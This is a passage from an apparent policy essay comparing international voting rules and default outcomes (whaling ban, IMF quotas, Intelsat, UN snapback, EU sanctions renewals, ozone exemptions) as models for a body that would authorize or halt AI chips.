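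Iranian officials also used the split votes to attack the decisions. In September 2026 they complained that the Board had acted "nonconsensually" (Al-Monitor, 2026), and in a statement quoted in Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution* they called the June result a "shaky vote". An authorizing body that halted chips with 19 of 35 votes could expect the same complaint from more powerful governments.

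### Supermajority: the ban on whaling

The International Whaling Commission makes most decisions by simple majority, but changing its Schedule, which sets catch limits, requires a three-quarters majority of the members voting. The rule is in the founding treaty, which Overheid.nl reprints as *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst* (1946).

In 1972 a UN conference called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling, a speaker recalled at a US congressional hearing (1982). The following year a moratorium proposal in the International Whaling Commission won a majority but not the three quarters it needed. Over the next decade the commission's membership more than doubled, and many of the new members opposed whaling. On 23 July 1982 the commission adopted a ban by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions. The ban needed 24 of the 32 votes cast, and it would have failed if two of the abstainers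 had voted no.

The whaling ban set catch limits at zero from the 1986 season. It promised a scientific assessment by 1990 but had no expiry date, so lifting it also takes three quarters of the votes. Herro reported in *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* that members voted 33 to 32 in 2006 for a resolution that called the ban "no longer necessary". The resolution did not lift the ban, because setting new catch limits would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. Talks on a compromise collapsed in 2010. In September 2018 Japan proposed a return to commercial whaling and a lower threshold for setting catch limits, and lost 41 to 27.

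The commission could still reach a three-quarters majority on other questions. At the same 2018 meeting, it changed the limits on hunting by indigenous peoples, and the amendments took effect that December, according to the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946 Schedule* (2018).

The whaling rule requires three quarters of votes to impose a ban and three quarters to lift one, which creates the gap between stopping and resuming that theory describes. When 65 members vote, the status quo holds if 17 to 48 of them favor a ban, whether or not one is in force. Opponents of whaling spent about ten years as a majority or near-majority without getting a ban, and supporters of whaling could not lift the ban when they had a majority. A halt to AI computing under the same rule could likewise stay in force for decades after losing majority support.

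#### The right to object

The whaling treaty lets a government exempt itself from a new limit by objecting within ninety days. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union voted against the 1982 whaling ban, and all four then objected to it. An objection also delays the change for every other government. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1982) lists 5 November 1982 as the starting date for most of that year's amendments and 3 February 1983 for the rest, including the ban.

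Peru soon withdrew its objection to the whaling ban. Japan withdrew its objection after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, then hunted whales under an exemption for scientific research. Norway has continued to hunt under its objection. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation against the ban. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, but stopped hunting in the Antarctic.

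Most whaling countries stopped after the vote to ban commercial whaling, although the ban did not bind its strongest opponents. Industrial whalers had killed almost three million great whales in the twentieth century by the time of the vote, according to *Celebrating the global ban on commercial whaling* (2022), an article by the environmental campaign group EIA.

The right to object probably helped keep those opponents in the commission, since Japan stayed for almost 37 years after losing the vote. Locked chips would remove this option, because under Buterin's all-or-nothing scheme members could not exempt an objector even if they wanted to. A government that expected to be outvoted would have to protect itself before joining, by demanding a veto or refusing to install the chips.

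### Weighted votes: the monetary fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble. Each member has the same small number of basic votes, plus more in proportion to its quota, which is roughly the money it pays in. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and Japan and China have a little over 6% each. Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast. A few, such as changing the quotas, need 85% of all the votes, so only the United States can block them alone.

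The threshold for the most important decisions used to be 80%, the figure that worried Keynes. In the 1970s the American share of the vote was about to fall below a fifth, which would have ended the American veto, so the members raised the threshold to 85%.

The veto's effect was clearest after December 2010, when governors with about 95% of the votes approved a plan to double the quotas and give emerging economies a larger share. The plan included an amendment to the IMF's charter, which needed formal acceptance by three fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes. The Obama administration had helped negotiate the plan and supported it, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015. It took effect in January 2016. China's Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank opened the same month, and many observers saw it partly as a response to the delay.

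The United States never voted against the IMF reform, but with more than 15% of the votes, it could block the reform by failing to finish its domestic procedures. If permission to run AI chips lapsed unless members renewed it by the same threshold, similar inaction by a legislature would halt AI chips worldwide. Governments would need officials with standing authority to sign each renewal, or one country's budget fights could cause an unwarranted halt. Japan, China and Germany, which together have about 17% of the IMF's votes, could also cause a halt under this rule if all three withheld renewal.

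### Weighted votes: Intelsat

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites, gave the United States even more power. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe Intelsat's voting and propose the organization as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

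The founders based votes on expected use of the satellites, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 61% of the votes. (MacAskill and Hadshar give 60.1%, probably a slip, because their other figures fit 61% better.) Every founder's share shrank in proportion as new members joined, but new members could receive at most 17% in total, so the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

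The United States could block any decision, but it could not make the important ones alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed the American votes plus 12.5% from other members, so at least some Europeans had to agree. After sixty days without agreement, the 12.5% requirement dropped to 8.5% for some decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%. The European governments together could therefore delay a budget for sixty days, but could not stop it if the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia all wanted it.

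Intelsat used a voting threshold that changed with time. Applied to chip authorization, its rule would let the Europeans halt the chips for sixty days, after which the United States and its three partners could restart them. Lowering the number of votes needed to resume has the same effect as raising the number needed to prolong a halt, so Intelsat is a precedent for the rising schedule discussed earlier, though a weak one because its members made most decisions unanimously.

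Intelsat was set up quickly. A US law committed the country to a global satellite system in August 1962, the founders signed interim agreements two years later, and the first satellite went up in April 1965. MacAskill and Hadshar think this speed came from involving few governments and postponing the hardest questions. The Europeans accepted American dominance in return for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%, regardless of how much the United States used the system.

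The United States was willing to give up later influence for early control because it expected its technical lead to shrink. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that it may not make this trade over AI if it expects its lead to grow. But it depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, because Taiwanese and Dutch companies are essential to the chip supply chain. Some allies therefore have more to bargain with than the Europeans had in 1964.

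#### An Intelsat for AI

MacAskill proposes specific vote shares and thresholds in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), though he expects many of the details to be wrong. The United States would have 52% of the votes, and eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15%. Most decisions would require a simple majority. Major decisions would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

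MacAskill wants the project to be able to pause, and thinks that a pause of even a few months could be extremely valuable. Pausing is not on his list of major decisions, though, which includes deploying a model and releasing its weights. The United States, with 52% of the vote, could therefore decide alone whether to pause, unless a safety policy already adopted by a two-thirds vote required it.

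The proposal also includes a way to bypass the vote. The project's data centers, half of them in the United States, would have kill switches "which leadership from all founding members have access to". MacAskill intends these to stop the American government from seizing the data centers once they had produced AGI. He does not specify how many founders must act together. If all nine had to, the United States could prevent the shutdown, which would defeat the switches' purpose. If any one could, the most alarmed of the nine would decide for everyone. A threshold of four or five would avoid both problems, although the United States might not accept it.

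### The veto: the Baruch Plan

Governments first argued about a veto over a dangerous technology in 1946. That June, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs once the authority's controls were working. He also insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," which meant that the permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over punishment for nuclear violations.

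The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan to ban and destroy the bombs first and keep the veto. In December the Soviet government conceded that the veto need not apply to the daily work of inspectors, but it insisted on keeping the veto over punishment. The commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union used its veto in June 1948 to block a resolution that nine of the eleven members supported. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

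The Soviet Union could count on only two of the commission's twelve votes, so it had good reason to expect that it would always lose under majority rule. Buchanan and Tullock's argument for compromise fails in this situation.

Some American officials, including Dean Acheson, thought Baruch's demand was pointless. If a great power broke the agreement, they reasoned, the others would rearm or go to war regardless of the vote in New York. Dropping the demand probably would not have saved the plan either, because the Soviet government was already building a bomb and distrusted a scheme that let the Americans keep their bombs in the meantime.

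A lock in the chip would change part of this dispute if chips stopped working by default unless every great power signed to keep them running. A violator could not then use its veto to protect its own chips, but any other signatory could stop those chips only by stopping everyone else's too. Punishing only the violator would still raise Baruch's problem of whether the violator could veto the penalty.

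### Consensus: the talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). In 2013 its members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, but they did not agree to start drafting rules until thirteen years later.

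Experts met informally on lethal autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, when members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) set up a formal group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2021 the members told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025). The same report says that three regional groups failed to find a chair for the 2025 annual meeting. Uganda's ambassador eventually took the post, on the understanding that the meeting would last one day and hold no general debate.

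The decisive conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for a newsletter whose publisher supports a treaty, describes it hour by hour. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening objections had put every operative part of it in brackets. On Friday delegates considered a "framework protocol", which few of them seemed to understand.

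At talks on "killer robots", the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about 2 a.m. on Saturday. Russia objected to both, and they were removed by 3:30 a.m. Members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the conference president confirmed some countries had objected to "negotiate". The progress since 2021 was that members agreed to elaborate "an instrument" rather than "possible measures".

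Most governments wanted a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted the supporters halfway through the conference. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they made up more than three quarters of its 128 members. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) notes that 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject three weeks earlier. Under the whaling commission's three-quarters rule, the proposal for a binding protocol might have passed on the Monday.

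The argument for consensus in the talks on autonomous weapons is that a vote would not have bound the countries that matter. Russia and the United States are among the leading developers of these weapons, and neither would have had to join a protocol it had voted against. In the 1990s, governments that lost patience with the same forum, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, negotiated a ban on anti-personnel landmines outside it. More than 160 countries joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Critics of consensus, such as the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reply that a decade of discussion under that rule had also brought no meaningful progress.

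Løvold adds that the head of Russia's delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Delegates often lack instructions, and under consensus one such delegate can block a decision. If the decision had been whether to halt AI computing, the chips would have kept running, whereas they would have stopped if it had been a weekly renewal of permission to run them.

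### Comparing the outcomes

| Decision | Rule | How long it took | What the opponents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's first report to the Security Council, 2006 | Majority of votes cast | 3½ years from the first revelations | Iran continued enrichment |
| Iran's second report, 2026 | Majority of votes cast | Almost 15 months from the finding | Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |
| Whaling ban, 1982 | Three quarters of votes cast | 10 years from the UN's call | Four governments opted out, and Japan eventually left |
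| IMF reform, 2010 | 85% of weighted votes | 5 years from approval to taking effect | Congress delayed it, then accepted it |
| Intelsat's interim agreements, 1964 | Negotiation among a few allies | 2 years | The Europeans later won a cap on the American vote |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Majority in the commission, veto in the Council | 6 months to a vote, but it never took effect | The Soviet Union blocked it and built a bomb |
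| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | Consensus | 13 years to start drafting | Russia and the United States kept a veto over the result |

The majority votes in the table took less time to reach than the two supermajority decisions took to come into effect. But the periods start and end at different points, and seven decisions are far too few to separate the effect of a voting rule from the effect of the subject being decided. Majority rule was not always fast. The IAEA took three and a half years to report Iran for the first time, although eighteen votes would have been enough on any day. Consensus took longest, but it governed the only negotiation in which several major military powers expected to give up a weapon they wanted.

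Governments seem readier to accept majority rule where they can ignore the outcome. The IAEA's Board can find a country in noncompliance but cannot enter its buildings. The International Whaling Commission lets members opt out of its decisions. The most powerful governments insisted on a veto where the stakes were higher or the result was harder to escape, as with the atomic bomb and the IMF's quotas. The European Union is an important exception. It regularly binds outvoted members, but they share courts, a budget and a large market that they do not want to leave.

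None of these bodies could switch off a member's equipment. Intelsat came closest because it owned its satellites, but its members had founded it to keep them running. In November 2025, twelve governments abstained on a resolution requesting information from Iran. Some of them might have voted no if the resolution had immediately shut down a power station. Only nineteen governments voted in favor, so the resolution would have lost its majority of the whole Board if two of them had changed their minds.

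## The record of rules that decide what happens when no vote passes

Two arms control treaties from the 1990s, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty, allow a government that suspects another of cheating to request an inspection at short notice. Under both, an executive council votes on the request, but the defaults are opposite. An inspection goes ahead under the Chemical Weapons Convention unless the council votes to stop it, while the Test-Ban Treaty requires the council to approve it first.

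### Two inspections with opposite defaults

Under *Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless the council rejects the request within twelve hours as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Rejection takes three quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accusing nor the accused government may vote. If both have seats, 39 members can vote, so any nine of them (39 − 31 + 1) can block a rejection by voting against it, abstaining or missing the meeting.

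The test ban treaty, reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), gives its 51-member council 96 hours to decide whether to approve an inspection, which needs at least 30 votes in favor. The two governments concerned cannot vote here either, so if both have seats, 20 of the other 49 members can block the inspection by voting against it or abstaining.

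If between about 23% and 61% of voting members want an inspection and all the others vote against it, the inspection goes ahead under the chemical treaty but not under the nuclear one.

The test ban treaty changes its default once inspectors have arrived. They must report within 25 days of the council approving the inspection, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the council votes within 72 hours of the report to end it.

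| Decision about a nuclear test inspection | Votes required, out of 51 | If too few members vote for it |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | 30 to approve | It does not start |
| Continue after the first report | 26 to stop | It continues |
| Drill for evidence | 26 to approve | No drilling |
| Extend the inspection from 60 days to as many as 130 | 26 to approve | It ends after 60 days |
| End early, if the inspectors recommend it | 34 to refuse | It ends |

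An authorizing body could treat a halt the same way. Starting one would take a clear majority, and it would then continue unless members voted to end it. The technical staff could recommend ending it early, and their recommendation would take effect unless two thirds of the members objected. Supporters of the halt would not have to win a new vote every month to continue it, but they would have trouble prolonging it once the staff thought the danger had passed.

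The 30-vote threshold was a late compromise. An earlier draft of the test ban treaty required a simple majority of 26, while China wanted two thirds, or 34. China had reason to think other governments might one day want to inspect its test site. Similarly, a country with many data centers would expect to be the target of most alarms about AI.

No government has used either procedure. Nobody has requested a challenge inspection since the chemical weapons treaty took effect in 1997. According to CTBTO, the organization set up to run the nuclear test ban treaty, inspections can begin only once that treaty enters into force. This requires ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified.

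The chemical weapons rule has not produced a stream of frivolous requests, even though a single government can start an inspection and nine others can protect it by not voting against it. But governments may be leaving the power unused because they expect retaliation or embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. The council has also generally decided by consensus, according to OPCW's *Executive Council*, a page from the organization that runs the convention. If a fifteen-member body copied this rule for halts, one member could request a halt and three others could protect it. A halt would be very easy under the rules, but members might never dare to request one.

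### The reverse veto

Each of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can use its veto to stop the Council from undoing an earlier action, as well as from taking a new one. Sanctions without an expiry date continue until the Council votes to end them, and any permanent member can veto that decision. The legal scholar David Caron described this effect in 1993 and called it the "reverse veto".

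The best-known case is the sanctions that the Council imposed on Iraq, without an end date, after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) describes how the reverse veto let the United States prevent the Council from easing them. The main sanctions lasted until May 2003, after an American-led invasion had overthrown the Iraqi government.

A halt on AI chips could last just as long if ending it required a vote that any of the great powers could veto. Caron proposed that the original resolution let a supermajority of the Council end the measure, with no permanent member able to veto that decision. An expiry date is simpler, and the Council used one in 2001, when it limited some sanctions on Liberia to a year. But with an expiry date, any permanent member can end the measure by vetoing its renewal.

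### How Iran's sanctions came back without a vote to restore them

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had to find a way around both kinds of veto. Between 2006 and 2010, the Security Council had passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear program, most of which imposed or tightened sanctions. Iran wanted the sanctions lifted in return for limits on its program. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran later broke its promises.

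Their solution is in Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015). Any state in the deal could notify the Council that it believed another was guilty of "significant non-performance". The Council then had thirty days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the six old resolutions would apply again from midnight Greenwich time, a mechanism that became known as the snapback.

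The vote was on continuing the sanctions relief, so the sanctions returned if no resolution passed. Britain, France or the United States could therefore restore them alone by making a complaint and then vetoing the resolution to continue the relief. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this.

Galbraith calls this kind of clause a "trigger termination" and divides it into three parts: who can activate it, what standard they must apply, and how long it takes. In this deal, any one of seven countries (China, France, Germany, Iran, Russia, Britain and the United States) could activate the clause based on its own belief, and the wait was thirty days. A dispute procedure of up to 35 days came first, bringing the total to about 65 days.

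A second deadline had the opposite default. If nobody activated the snapback by 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's formal adoption, Resolution 2231 would expire and the old sanctions would be gone for good.

Galbraith thought the clause was essential to the deal and worth its drawbacks. Without it, the governments most worried about Iranian cheating might not have agreed to lift the sanctions. A member of an authorizing body might similarly accept long authorizations more readily if it knew that it could call a vote at any time and that the chips would stop unless the vote passed. But Galbraith found the clause barely lawful, because one country's belief was enough to trigger it, and she recommended higher thresholds in future, such as two permanent members or a majority of the Council. She also expected countries to use such powers rarely, since a country that acted alone would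 take all the blame.

#### The failed attempt of 2020

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. In August 2020 it tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council's president took no action on the American notice. When the thirty days ran out, the United States announced that the sanctions were back. Hardly any other government treated them as restored, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The drafters had specified what would happen if no vote passed, but had not provided a way to decide who was entitled to start the thirty-day period.

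#### The votes of September 2025

France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, activated the snapback on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran signed an inspection agreement with the nuclear agency on 9 September, but the Europeans found it insufficient, and Iran canceled it that November.

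The Council voted on 19 September on whether to continue sanctions relief for Iran. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records four votes in favor (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia), nine against and two abstentions. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month postponement, which failed by the same vote.

| Date | Question before the Security Council | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
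|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue the relief from sanctions | 4 | 9 | 2 | Sanctions due to return |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend Resolution 2231 for six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Sanctions returned the next day |
| 12 March 2026 | Discuss Iran under the old agenda item | 11 | 2 | 2 | The meeting went ahead, since a veto does not apply to procedure |
| 17 September 2026 | Extend the sanctions experts' mandate for a year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed, so the mandate lapsed |

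The default decided the outcome in September 2025. The Council voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned because only four of the fifteen members voted in favor, too few to pass even without a Western veto. If the Council had instead voted on whether to restore the sanctions, and every member had taken the same side, the nine opponents of relief would have supplied exactly the nine votes needed, but Russia and China would have vetoed the resolution.

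#### Two views of the law

Russia's delegate told the Council on 26 September that "there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia and China argued that the three European governments lacked the standing to activate the clause and had not followed the right procedure. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired completely on 18 October 2025, and the sanctions ended with it.

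Most other members and the UN Secretariat considered the snapback valid. The Secretariat restored the sanctions list and the website of the committee that oversees the sanctions, according to a June 2026 UN meeting record. No court had the job of settling the question, so each government applied the law as it understood it. The United States accused Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of the restored sanctions (VOA).

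Russia and China also prevented the Council from running the sanctions. The sanctions committee works by consensus, and Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that the two blocked updates to the sanctions list and rejected the Secretariat's candidates for a panel of expert monitors. In March they held up the Council's entire monthly program because it included a briefing on the committee. The dispute also kept the Council from agreeing on chairs for any of its committees, including those unrelated to Iran. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reported in August that the chairs were still undecided. On 10 September, a day after the nuclear agency's board reported Iran, the sanctions committee still had no chair or experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN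 Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

The mandate of the UN experts monitoring sanctions on Iran was due to end on 26 September 2026 (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). Nine days earlier, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend it for a year. The sanctions stayed in force because they had no expiry date (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Russia and China could stop Western governments from keeping the monitors but could not end the sanctions, because each side's veto protected only what would happen by default.

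Russia had ended monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in the same way in March 2024. The United States and ten other countries then set up their own monitoring team outside the UN. After the September veto, France raised the possibility of studying other ways to enforce the Iran sanctions, and by October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor them (Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

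The restored sanctions have brought back the reverse veto. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war that had begun in February. Any relief from UN sanctions would need approval from the divided Council, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal as ‘snapback’ divide clouds path* (2026). France or Britain could therefore veto relief that Washington had promised. Russia and China, which say the sanctions do not exist, might also hesitate to vote to lift them.

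#### A snapback for chips

An authorizing body could borrow the basic idea. Authorization would continue without a regular vote until one member raised an alarm. The chips would then stop after a fixed period unless enough members voted to keep them running. Ordinary absences would not cause a halt, and no member could hold up a routine renewal to win a concession, though any member could threaten to raise an alarm.

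Somebody, perhaps a secretariat, would have to sign every week until a member raised an alarm, and then stop if the vote failed. Like the custodian needed for a halt that expires, the secretariat could misuse this position, so the body might want to split the signing key among several officials. Thirty days would also be much too long for an AI emergency. That wait was workable under the nuclear deal because enriching uranium takes time and inspectors had usually been able to watch it.

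The American attempt in 2020 suggests that the charter should name the members entitled to raise an alarm and state exactly when they lose that right. A clause that depends on whether a member "believes" something may be easier to defend than one that requires proof, but opponents will still look for a procedural flaw.

### Europe's renewals by unanimity

The European Union has more experience than any other organization of repeatedly renewing a contentious measure. It imposed its main economic sanctions on Russia in July 2014 and extended them every six months from 2015. Each extension required the agreement of every member government, and by the end of 2025 they had agreed more than twenty times.

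Individual governments used these deadlines to demand concessions. In January 2025, after Ukraine stopped Russian gas from crossing its territory, Hungary held up the extension of the economic sanctions until the European Commission gave it assurances about energy supplies. In March 2025 Hungary delayed the renewal of a separate list of sanctioned people, which also expires every six months. After the other governments removed four living people, including the businessman Viatcheslav Kantor and Russia's sports minister, Hungary agreed to renew the rest of the roughly 2,400 names.

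These were small concessions in exchange for keeping the sanctions. Hungary depended on the other governments for money and market access, and it would have taken all the blame if the sanctions had lapsed. A member of a global authorizing body might depend on the others much less.

Founders should also be careful about applying the European record to weekly renewals. If every renewal had a 10% risk of failing, twenty in a row would still succeed about one time in eight. At that risk, a weekly authorization would lapse after ten weeks on average. Even at a 1% risk, it would have a 41% chance of lapsing at least once in a year.

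#### The freeze of December 2025

By late 2025 the sanctions covered about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets held in the EU. Most governments wanted to keep this money frozen, and many hoped to use it to support Ukraine. But a single government could have released it by refusing the next renewal, due by the end of January 2026.

On 12 December 2025 the EU moved the freeze to a different legal basis, Article 122 of one of its founding treaties, which covers economic emergencies. A decision under this article needs only a qualified majority, meaning at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the move but could not block it. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called the decision unlawful.

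The decision changed the default as well as the voting threshold. The old freeze expired every six months unless it was renewed, and one government could have ended it by refusing. The new freeze stays in place while the emergency lasts unless a qualified majority votes to end it. The other sanctions on Russia still needed unanimous renewal.

Supporters of the change could argue that Russia's war threatened Europe's economy, and that Article 122 was meant to let governments act quickly in an emergency. But this approach makes it hard for a government to know how far it can rely on its veto. If Hungary agreed in 2014 to sanctions that needed its consent twice a year, it had reason to feel cheated when the others found a way to continue part of them without it.

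In an authorizing body, a member that relied on its veto over renewal would need to check every other clause that could produce a valid signature. Suppose renewal takes all fifteen votes, but an emergency clause lets nine members issue a temporary authorization as often as they like. Nine of the other members could then keep the chips running despite the veto.

### Aid to Syria: a permission everyone wanted in some form

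Europe's governments kept renewing their sanctions, but the Security Council let a permission lapse in July 2023 even though every member had voted to extend it in some form.

In July 2014 the Security Council allowed UN aid convoys to enter Syria from neighboring countries without the Syrian government's consent. The permission needed regular renewal, and Russia, Syria's ally, used its veto to narrow it. The Council originally approved four border crossings, then cut them to two in January 2020 and to one that July. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a one-year renewal, and the Council agreed on six months instead.

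The permission for the last crossing, Bab al-Hawa, expired on 10 July 2023. The crossing served an area of northwestern Syria where about four million people lived, many of them dependent on aid. The next day the Council voted on a nine-month extension. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed a six-month extension with conditions more favorable to the Syrian government. Only Russia and China supported it, while Britain, France and the United States voted against it.

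All fifteen members had voted for one extension or the other, but the Council passed neither. If an authorizing body's members disagreed about whether to renew for three months or six, or about a new rule attached to the renewal, the chips could stop even though no member wanted them to.

A body could avoid this by voting first on an unchanged extension, then on any new terms. The fallback in Aarne and Petrie's chip design, where fewer approvers can extend the existing rules, would have much the same effect. An unchanged extension would not have helped if Russia had vetoed that too, so a lower threshold for the fallback matters more than the order of the votes. Alternatively, if every member had voted for some extension, the shortest one that any of them had voted for could take effect automatically. That would have kept the crossing open for six months, but it would also reward members for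 proposing short extensions, since the shortest would always take effect.

The UN later reopened the crossing with the Syrian government's consent. Syria first offered it three days after the lapse, with conditions that UN officials considered unacceptable. The two sides reached an understanding in August, and convoys used Bab al-Hawa again from 19 September, ten weeks after the permission expired. Two smaller crossings stayed open in the meantime because Syria had separately agreed to them after an earthquake that February.

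The aid resumed, but on the Syrian government's terms. The original decision was meant to keep the crossing open over the government's objection, and the Council could no longer do that. When a permission lapses, the power to grant it may pass to whoever can quickly offer a substitute. After a lapse in chip authorization, that could be a manufacturer that can still install new firmware, or a government with a secret bypass.

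### Exemptions from the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by restricting chemicals that destroy it. Developed countries had to stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for most purposes by January 1996. A government that still needed some could ask for an essential-use exemption, which the treaty's members could approve, usually for a year or two at a time. If they did not approve it, the ban applied.

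An applicant had to show that the use was necessary for health or safety, or critical to society, and that no alternative was technically and economically feasible. It also had to show that it had tried to reduce emissions and that existing stocks were not enough. A technical panel examined each request and recommended an amount before the members' annual meeting. The members decided by consensus, though they could have decided by a two-thirds vote if consensus had failed.

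Most of the exempted CFCs went into inhalers for asthma and other lung diseases. Doctors could not do without inhalers, and drug companies needed years to develop and test ones that used a different propellant. As the new inhalers reached the market, the panel recommended and the members approved smaller exemptions. Exemptions for inhalers started at thousands of tonnes a year and ended in the mid-2010s.

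This is the most successful case of permission that lapses unless a vote renews it. Applicants had to keep explaining why they still needed an exception, and they could see that the explanation would eventually stop being accepted. But the members also had an outside expert body to rely on, clear criteria, and a product that companies could replace. Each exemption covered a specified quantity for a specified purpose, so refusing one did not stop all other uses.

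The procedure would suit exemptions during a long halt better than it would suit the weekly authorization. Members could renew exemptions each year for particular uses, such as hospital systems or safety research, after technical staff had checked whether smaller or older models would do. The CFC panel could ask whether a patient had another inhaler, but an AI panel would have more difficulty checking that researchers were using exempted chips only for their declared purpose.

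#### A deadlock over pesticides

Members of the same treaty disagreed badly about methyl bromide, a pesticide that developed countries had to give up by January 2005. Farmers could receive similar exemptions for critical uses, and the United States wanted a large one, mainly for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Some other governments thought alternatives were available and the request would undermine the ban. At their November 2003 meeting in Nairobi, the members could not agree on any exemptions for 2005.

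They agreed on the amounts at an extra meeting in Montreal in March 2004, setting the American exemption at 35% of the country's 1991 use. The ban was still nine months away, so the deadlock in Nairobi had not cut off any farmer's supply.

An authorizing body could similarly vote well before an authorization ran out, to leave time for a second vote. But if it also issued the signatures months in advance, it could not withhold them in response to a later alarm. Members could solve this by voting on each authorization a month ahead and releasing the signatures only on the day the old authorization expired. They would then have a month to vote again if the first vote failed, and could still withhold the signatures in an emergency.

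### Seabed mining: approval unless enough members object

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Anyone who wants to explore or mine there submits a plan of work. A commission of experts reviews the plan, and then the authority's 36-member council decides. A 1994 agreement, which rewrote the mining rules to satisfy industrial countries, makes approval the default once the commission recommends it.

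The council can reject a recommended plan only by a two-thirds majority of members voting, including a majority in each of its four voting chambers. If it does not decide within a set period, normally sixty days, the plan counts as approved.

Three of the chambers have only four members each: one for major consumers of the minerals, one for major investors in seabed mining, and one for major exporters of the minerals. If two of the four members in one such chamber support a plan, the chamber has no majority for rejecting it, so those two governments can secure approval even if the other 34 of the council's 36 members vote to reject it.

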